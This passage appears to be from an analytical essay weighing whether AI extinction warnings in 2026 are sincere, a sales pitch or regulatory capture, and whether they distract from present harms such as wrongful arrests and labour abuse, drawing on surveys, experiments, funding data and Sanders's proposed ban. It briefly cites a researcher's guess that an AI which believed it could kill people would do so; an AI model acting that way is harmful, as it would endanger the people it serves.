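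Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing back to the name. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender says they needed a name that would cover a set of unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. People now use the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and produce text. Using one name for all of them suggests that one technology can do all of these things, which she considers part of the marketing.

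In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that people who protest against "AI" as though it were one agent unintentionally strengthen the companies' hype and power, because the term doesn't refer to any coherent thing. A protester who blames "AI" for a lost job or a polluted town attributes to the technology what a particular employer or datacentre owner did.

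The coin image fits Anthropic well, because the same people fear the technology and sell it. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and then built some of the most capable models in the world. The image doesn't suit Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AI development, by force if necessary. Bender and Hanna give this difference little weight. The notice for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticises leading Democrats for growing closer to the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters", as if the two were one lobby.

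Agreement between the two camps doesn't show that they are wrong, either. A company that sells electricity from a dam and the villagers who live below it both believe that the dam holds a great deal of water, though they want opposite things done about it. Someone who doubts this has to check the water level, and someone who doubts what both camps believe about AI likewise has to examine the evidence.

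### Lying, selling and lobbying

People who call extinction warnings a sales pitch may mean that those giving the warnings are lying, that the warnings are sincere but still help to sell AI, or that the warnings are a way of obtaining laws that favour the biggest companies. Many writers move between these claims without distinguishing them. Tenbarge (2026), for example, covers all three in one sentence of *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calling apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation, "based on literally nothing".

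Serazio (2026) makes a more careful argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He teaches communication at Boston College and accepts that the risks may be real, but he argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Investors have put huge sums into AI and need to believe they are buying something extraordinary, and a warning that it could end civilisation supports that belief. Customers may then reason that such a powerful program can handle their office email.

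In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) calls all such stories "clearly false". He rewrote "AI 2027", so he has a side in the dispute. His evidence is good against the charge of lying, but much less relevant to Serazio's claim.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

The resignation that set off the September alarm is the best test case because critics have used it to support all three charges and much of it happened in public.

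Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he said, executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and expressed more fear in private.

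He then addressed why such people would go on building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but thought they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He favoured agreements among American companies to limit the pace of development, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

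In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon's criticism is narrower than the headlines suggest. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried about what it would do later.

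Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger also considered the current risk low, a qualification that was repeated less often than the percentage. Her headline left out the "more than".

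Coxon's thread began shortly after 5 p.m. on Tuesday, 8 September, in San Francisco, and Hubinger replied about 83 minutes later, according to the times encoded in X's post numbers. The Associated Press story in MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), also says that Coxon posted on Tuesday. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, implies that it was Monday, which appears to be a slip. Stanciuc says that Hubinger replied the "following day" because it was already Wednesday in London.

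The length of Coxon's time at Anthropic caused a nastier argument. Tenbarge, citing a post on X by the technology critic Ed Zitron, wrote that Coxon had reportedly been there for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Marcus complained of lies on the subject, possibly derived from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and of a thread that cast Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon gives the most specific figure in his interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, where he says he spent four months at Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI for more than two years. So "three years" is right for the two companies together and six weeks is probably wrong, but readers who thought he had been at Anthropic for a long time were also mistaken.

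Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so in principle he gains from anything that makes AI in general look powerful. But he called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested that governments might have to ban the improvements on which its value depends, which would be an odd way to try to profit from those shares.

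The audience was enormous, even if nobody knows how many people were in it. The Associated Press said that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills gave 115 million views for the first post on Wednesday, and Newton 159 million on Thursday, when Hubinger's reply stood at 41 million. These are counts of views, and X counts a person who scrolls past a post twice as two, so the agency's "people" is too strong. (The 24.1 million in Zeteo's report was probably the figure for another post in the thread.)

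Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, doesn't think the publicity around Coxon's resignation was a conspiracy, though some of the facts look suspicious at first. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert, an AI researcher who puts the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, also suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the news. But people who resign in protest normally want publicity, and nobody involved seems to have expected this much. Lambert's explanation is that "fear sells", which is true for newspapers and social networks because they make money from attention.

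### Who counted as an expert?

Ball was struck that a junior researcher could set off a worldwide panic by repeating what Bostrom had written in 2014. He found "remarkably—I would say dismayingly—little interrogation" of where the claims came from, and blamed the assumption that whoever makes a technology must understand its consequences. His example is a 9 September interview on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Seymour similarly objects that the insiders' technical talk of goals starts as description and turns into prophecy.

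Marcus draws the most useful distinction, between knowing what people at AI companies believe and knowing whether they are right. Coxon had worked among them for three years, so he could report their beliefs. Marcus sees less reason to think that AI company staff have wide knowledge of how the world works outside their speciality, so Coxon may be a poor judge of whether his colleagues' fears will come true.

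Judging the extinction claim requires knowledge from several fields. A pretraining researcher may know better than almost anyone how fast models are improving, and may have used systems that the public hasn't seen. But it takes biologists to judge whether such a system could make and release a pathogen, and people who know armies to judge whether an army would hand over its weapons. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the editor Josh Marshall likewise questions insiders' knowledge of these areas. He compares their exchange of percentages to venture capitalists funding ten wild plans in the hope that one will pay off.

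Marshall nevertheless warns his own side against reflexively dismissing the insiders. He had seen left-leaning critics respond with little more than "I don't buy it", and thought this response suited what they already believed. He also quotes Marcus's first reaction to the thread, which was milder than the essay that followed. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but found his account of the thinking inside the companies disconcerting and plausible.

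The demand for expertise applies to the critics too. A linguist can explain why readers see a mind behind a text, and a science writer can explain how a myth spreads, but neither has special knowledge of how a war with machines would go. Broadcasters could have asked a virologist or a general on the same evening, which would have been a better correction than replacing one set of confident non-specialists with another.

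Lambert thinks working at the companies also distorts people's judgement. He describes a "religious energy" among employees, especially at Anthropic, and says they often seem out of touch in conversation. But he grants that many of them bet on this technology early and have repeatedly been right about its progress. These are the impressions of someone who knows the field. If they are accurate, outsiders should take insiders' forecasts of next year's models seriously but be more doubtful of their forecasts of human extinction.

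### Are the warners lying?

Probably not, in most cases. The evidence here is better than on almost any other point in the dispute.

Much of the reply to this charge rests on dates, since people can't have invented a fear to sell a product that nobody had yet made. Alexander reproduces part of a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI didn't exist then, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. Newton quotes a talk from 2022, before Claude existed, in which Hubinger guessed that an AI which believed it could kill people would do so.

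People with no product to sell give the same warnings. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The extinction figure warrants the same caution as the one from the group's earlier survey, but it is decent evidence of sincerity, because academics answering anonymously gain nothing by giving a high estimate.

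Alexander overstates the independence of some of the people he cites. He says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company when they raised the alarm in 2023, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to do so. His resignation makes him more credible. Kokotajlo's resignation also adds to his credibility, because he risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Financial interests don't reliably lead people to one view of the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

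Several of the sharpest critics concede that people who warn of extinction can be sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Ball thinks the industry's leading figures now seem to believe their own myth. Critics who grant this need to identify a particular person and a particular lie before they call anyone a "grifter".

None of this shows that every company's warnings are honest. Alexander quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of a meeting at OpenAI in about 2017, where an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a catastrophic arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Sincere fear and commercial ambition were both present at the meeting, and an outsider can't easily tell which one motivated a company's statement.

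### Does fear bring in money?

The timing supports the claim that sincere warnings still sell AI. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Newton put Anthropic's value at $965 billion that week. Anthropic's head of alignment science said that the company had no plan for the problem that could kill everybody. Ten weeks later, on 19 November, Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record, raising about $81 billion. It ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

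So the warning didn't frighten investors away. It's unclear whether it attracted any, because they could also judge the company by its sales and its models. Marcus claims that a decade of alarm has enriched the companies, but the timing doesn't establish this, and he gives no figures. Serazio correctly observes that the 2023 pause letter preceded hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but we would expect the same if warnings and investment both rose because the models kept getting better.

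Neither of them bases the claim on a measurement of how warnings affect investment. Measuring this would be difficult but possible. Economists often estimate the effect of news by comparing a company's share price over the following days with the price they would expect from the rest of the market's movements. For most of Marcus's decade, this would not have worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, because their valuations changed only when they raised money, often months apart. Anthropic's shares now have a daily price, so researchers could use this method after the next resignation. They could also run an experiment in which some managers read a warning like Hubinger's, others read an ordinary account of the same product, and both groups say whether they would buy it. Until someone has such results, the claim that fear sells AI is a plausible guess.

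Only part of an extinction warning seems likely to help sell AI. The warning combines the claim that AI is extremely powerful with the claim that nobody will be able to control it. The first claim may well appeal to investors, just as weapons makers advertise how destructive their products are because buyers expect to control where they are used. The second is more like a warning that cigarettes kill smokers, which tobacco companies spent decades denying. Hubinger's sentence about having no plan would also be hard to use in marketing. Alexander may have this in mind when he calls a plot to profit from such warnings "incredibly dumb".

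A company can keep the first half and soften the second, which is close to what Klonick accused OpenAI of doing after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The announcement drew heavy press coverage. Nine months later, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Alexander says that Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release. The caution may have been genuine, and it was also good publicity, which is the combination Serazio describes.

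Serazio's own research is a little awkward for his argument. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club and helps a child write a fan letter. The companies apparently prefer to leave extinction out of the advertising they pay for. He could reply that the warnings are aimed at investors rather than the customers who see the commercials. That may be right, but then his joke about office email loses its force.

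The warnings also hurt the companies. Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular. Newton reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in the same week as Coxon's posts, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Calculating the industry's net gain from fear would require subtracting its losses from lawsuits, delays and reduced trust, and no total for those losses is available either.

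Organisations that warn of extinction also benefit financially from alarm, as the companies do. Marcus estimates that people who give these warnings have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars" for their cause. Their organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, which gives them a motive to keep drawing attention to it. Malaria charities have the same motive, and in neither case does it show whether the danger exists.

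### Bootleggers, Baptists and Amodei's plan

Critics at both ends of politics charge that the warnings serve to capture regulation. Gebru argues this from the left, and Marc Andreessen gave the investors' version in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

Andreessen borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporters. Baptists wanted the laws on moral grounds, which gave them a respectable justification. Bootleggers wanted them because people who couldn't buy a drink in a shop would buy one from a bootlegger. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI may destroy the world, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free, open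 models. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thinks they usually do. He also said that some of the Baptists were paid to be pessimists.

A strength of the theory is that it works even if the people giving the warnings are honest. Alexander's evidence about 2013 doesn't refute it, because the bootlegger needs a sincere Baptist. The theory also applies to Andreessen. His firm invests in start-ups, some of which would have to pay to comply with new rules, and a person who profits from having no law can hide behind true believers in free markets just as easily.

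It also predicts that large AI companies will welcome safety laws. California tested this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The threshold exempted nearly every start-up, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway. Anthropic gave it lukewarm approval after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed a weaker successor, SB 53, which became law.

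The charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch now falls mainly on Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused the company of using fear as part of a strategy of "regulatory capture". Axios reported that he used the phrase again about "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", a plan that Amodei published in November 2026. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators for the leading laboratories, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

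The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, and at the end of 2026 that is arguably Anthropic, which counts against Sacks. But a trillion-dollar company can pay for audits and resident evaluators much more easily than a new rival can, so a rule may hurt the leader and still hurt the challenger more. Amodei also opposes a general pause, so his plan would let Anthropic keep competing. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on details such as which companies it covers, how it treats open models and who writes the tests. How frightened Amodei is won't settle the question, though it is relevant that he was already asking how to make rival developers cooperate in 2017, when he had no company of his own to protect.

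The charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch hardly applies to people who want a ban, since an established company may well lobby for expensive licences but not for a ban on its own product. Coxon suggested a temporary halt to improving models, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would forbid AI companies to build what they say they are building.

### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that Amodei signed in 2023. According to The Next Web, the new statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. They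 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The organisation behind the most famous extinction warning attacked Anthropic, the industry's most cautious company, just before a record share sale. That is hard to explain if such warnings are the industry's marketing. Not everyone who signed the attack shares the organisation's fears. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom, and some people who want AI to develop faster. Their signatures are evidence more of wide distrust of Anthropic than of agreement about extinction.

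A critic could answer that the statement is also an advertisement, since it tells investors that Anthropic may be about to build AI that improves itself. But if praise, resignation and denunciation all count as advertising, nothing anyone says about the danger could be evidence against the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which a superintelligence can always find another way to win. Serazio's version avoids this problem only if someone measures how the warnings affect sales and investment.

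The statement also shows that some risk researchers agree with the critics more than either group usually admits. Seymour's main objection to Anthropic is that it treats the danger as a reason to build the dangerous technology. The Center for AI Safety, which takes the danger seriously, now makes much the same objection.

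## Do extinction stories distract from harms happening now?

For about a decade, critics have argued that talk of extinction pulls attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI is already hurting. Many repeated this claim during the alarm of September 2026. Unlike a forecast of superintelligence, the claim is about things that have already happened, so people can look for evidence now.

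### The harms the critics mean

The worry that extinction stories distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it back at least to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make a machine takeover easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

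The claim reached a much larger audience in March 2023. An open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, and three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, but objected that the letter steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, their co-author Margaret Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

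In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of producing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They called the commitments toothless and thought the wording hinted at an apocalypse when it should have named real problems.

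Just after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, took him to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She argued that present harms fall mostly on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, whereas a superintelligence would threaten the position of men like Hinton. She added that women, particularly Black women, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI and had been easy to ignore.

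Hinton and Whittaker used "existential" differently. A wrongful arrest can wreck a person's life without being existential in the risk researchers' sense. But Whittaker's point about who gets heard doesn't depend on the definition. The definition alone can also determine which harms take priority. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. By that reasoning, almost any harm that leaves survivors is a lower priority.

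The claim that extinction stories distract from present harms came back strongly in September 2026. Ball (2026) made it in his headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess whether the executives calling for a slowdown believed what they said, but wrote that talk of extinction was "highly convenient" for them either way. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

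Between them, the 2023 texts and Lennard's article name these harms:

| Area | Harms |
|---|---|
| Work | Use of artists' and writers' work without payment; traumatic jobs labelling data and filtering output; wage theft through management software; layoffs followed by cheaper contract work |
| Policing and borders | Wrongful arrests, surveillance, automated border controls |
| Services | Discrimination in housing and health care |
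| Information | Deepfake pornography, defamation, and hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English |
| Power and resources | Control by a handful of companies, data centres, military uses |

A risk researcher could admit to drawing attention away from present harms and reply that everyone's death matters more. Whether extinction stories divert attention at all is a separate question, and a much easier one. They might divert public concern, news coverage, funding or lawmakers' time, and evidence that they divert one of these is weak evidence that they divert the others. A voter can worry about both biased software and superintelligence, but a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence has less time for biased software.

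### What extinction headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how extinction stories affect public concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

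The participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question combined several things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third.

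The table shows the average change in ratings after people read extinction headlines. A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the two researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find a few apparent effects by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
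| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | | +0.25† |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nearly all the figures in the last four rows are positive, but they should be negative if the headlines also crowded out concern about present harms. In February, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In June, when participants rated both kinds of harm, they considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read, and rated the two about equal in impact.

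The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May. It is the largest change in the table and goes in the direction the critics predicted. After the correction, it narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi report it openly and fairly conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. But their title and abstract say that extinction stories do not distract, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

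A rough calculation from the published figures gives the June estimate for impact a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop among people like the June participants is unlikely. But the May figure lies well outside that range, and chance alone would seldom produce so wide a gap. The gap might exist because half the May participants were British, or because each of them rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the June participants rated them all. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to tell from zero and wouldn't matter much if it were real.

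A more basic limitation of the ratings is that they didn't require participants to choose between dangers. A worried participant could give every danger a nine, but distraction depends on which dangers people put first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier experiments to rank outcomes, and offered those in the first a petition on responsible AI to sign, but the article's conclusion rests on the separate ratings.

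Participants also read only five headlines in one sitting, far less exposure than weeks of television interviews. The experiments tested readers, not the editors, funders and legislators whom most of the critics had in mind, so Hanna and Bender's essay could be right about regulators even if no reader's opinion changed. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the title of her article, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

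Polls from late 2026 fit that reading. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and a Gallup poll in which 70 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area. Those shares add up to well over 100 percent, so many Americans evidently hold both worries. The polls can't show how strong the opposition to data centres would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

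### News coverage and money

The argument from limited space seems strongest for news coverage. A television bulletin has a fixed length, so an interview about the end of the world takes minutes that could have gone to something else. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines when they say that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but this finding doesn't show what newspapers left out to make room for that coverage.

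Google searches are an indirect measure of interest. After the first big wave of warnings, in the spring of 2023, people searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" than they had between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by about one standard deviation (the typical size of the ups and downs in a series), and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by about half of one. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation.

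Growing interest in AI could have raised searches for all of these topics. With that interest held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics, but a rise of 0.4 for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. For most of the other topics, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Other events could have affected several of these searches at once, so the figures are weak evidence about causes, but they make it hard to argue that the warnings drew attention away from the critics. Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers unusually fast in or soon after that spring.

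Critics probably get this publicity because journalists covering extinction warnings need someone to disagree with them. The warnings bring Gebru a bigger audience, but she then spends her interviews responding to them, which follower counts don't show. She tells Duran that she finds herself explaining to the press that "magical machine gods don't exist", after which reporters ask how she knows. A researcher could measure this effect by comparing how much of each critic's airtime goes to wages, policing or data centres before and after a wave of warnings. They could also count stories about wrongful arrests over the same weeks, ideally in several countries that the wave reached at different times.

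Money is easier to trace, at least for a few organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years, or about $330,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave another $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose over the same period from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would put more than $200 million into work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

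So funding for this work did not collapse when extinction became a public subject, though it might have grown faster otherwise. Foundations take months to approve grants, so some of the August money may reflect decisions that began before the warnings. The figures are also three years old and cover two small organisations, which can't represent a whole field.

The distraction claim is more plausible for public money than for private donations. Many private donors to AI safety give because they fear a catastrophe, and without that fear they might well fund pandemic prevention or malaria nets rather than studies of biased hiring software. But a ministry that creates a fund for AI risks has to divide it among them, so spending on extinction research leaves less for work on present harms.

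### Can a government attend to both?

Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He didn't think the fear about coalitions had come true either. In his view, people worried about extinction and people worried about bias had often benefited from one another's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His statement counts for more than the same statement from a risk researcher, because he remains one of the best-known critics of extinction forecasts.

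His first piece of evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the months after the statement. These bills are weaker evidence than the order because introducing a bill takes little effort.

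Worries about AI probably reinforce one another. Many of the remedies overlap, because a company that has to document its training data, allow outside audits and pay for the damage it causes is easier to hold to account for both biased and dangerous products. Even the pause letter and the statement by Gebru and colleagues supported watermarks. Someone who already distrusts a technology company is also unlikely to trust it more after hearing about another danger.

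The counter-argument is that officials have limited time. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that extinction by AI had reached "tables in the White House and 10 Downing Street" even before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That may be true, and a danger to the whole world is a natural subject for a world summit, but this left at most a quarter of the programme for present harms such as wrongful arrests.

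The remedies for extinction risk and for present harms don't always overlap, either. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, on the theory that models trained with more computing are more dangerous. The facial recognition software that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit needed far less. A government could enforce such a threshold perfectly, or halt all work on the largest models, without preventing wrongful arrests like his.

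*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines how risk stories get into rules like this one. Oldenburg and Papyshev start from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a future made by technology that institutions take up and use to decide what to fund and regulate. They compare one text from each of three camps: "The Problem" by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute. They look at the future each text describes, who would win and lose in that future, the role the text gives to science, and how much room it leaves for people to change course.

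Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three treat the future as more or less settled unless people adopt their remedy. The institute wants a global off switch, Andreessen wants free markets, and Gebru's institute wants power shifted to the communities that technology harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such certainty narrows the choices a government considers. They would prefer governments to watch what AI systems do, compensate people who are harmed, and revise the rules as evidence comes in. Their criticism applies to the critics as well as the risk researchers. It also applies to the distraction claim, which often assumes that attention given to one camp's danger must be lost to the other's.

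The paper's argument is weak where it links stories to laws. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and that they describe a resemblance without explaining it. They say Biden's computing threshold sidelined labour and other economic harms, but the executive order that set it also had provisions on lost jobs. An official might also choose such a threshold simply because computing is easy to measure.

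Their own examples don't suggest that extinction stories have come to dominate government policy. They say the critics' view informed the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk. They describe the UK's AI Security Institute as working on misuse, bias and the resilience of society as well as catastrophic risks. In the United States, the larger threat to both camps' plans came from President Trump, who revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and replaced it with one that presents AI as a race for American leadership. Andreessen's camp influenced that policy more than fear of extinction did.

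Some risk researchers say the distraction runs the other way. Yudkowsky has complained that small present-day problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The two camps can't both have lost as much ground to each other as they say, though either might have lost some to people who want no new rules at all.

### Bernie Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders is a good test of whether extinction stories distract from present harms, because he built his career on wages and corporate power and then took up extinction risk. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported his call for a ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, so the alarm over Coxon can't have prompted it.

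Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. According to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), it would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti says it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

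Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, says that many on the left dismissed alarm like Sanders's as criti-hype. The magazine had published Seymour's attack on the "extinction fantasy" the day before Phillips's article. Phillips argues that the left should take the danger seriously and confront it with both organised labour and state regulation. On this view, Sanders is still addressing the same question of who controls a powerful industry.

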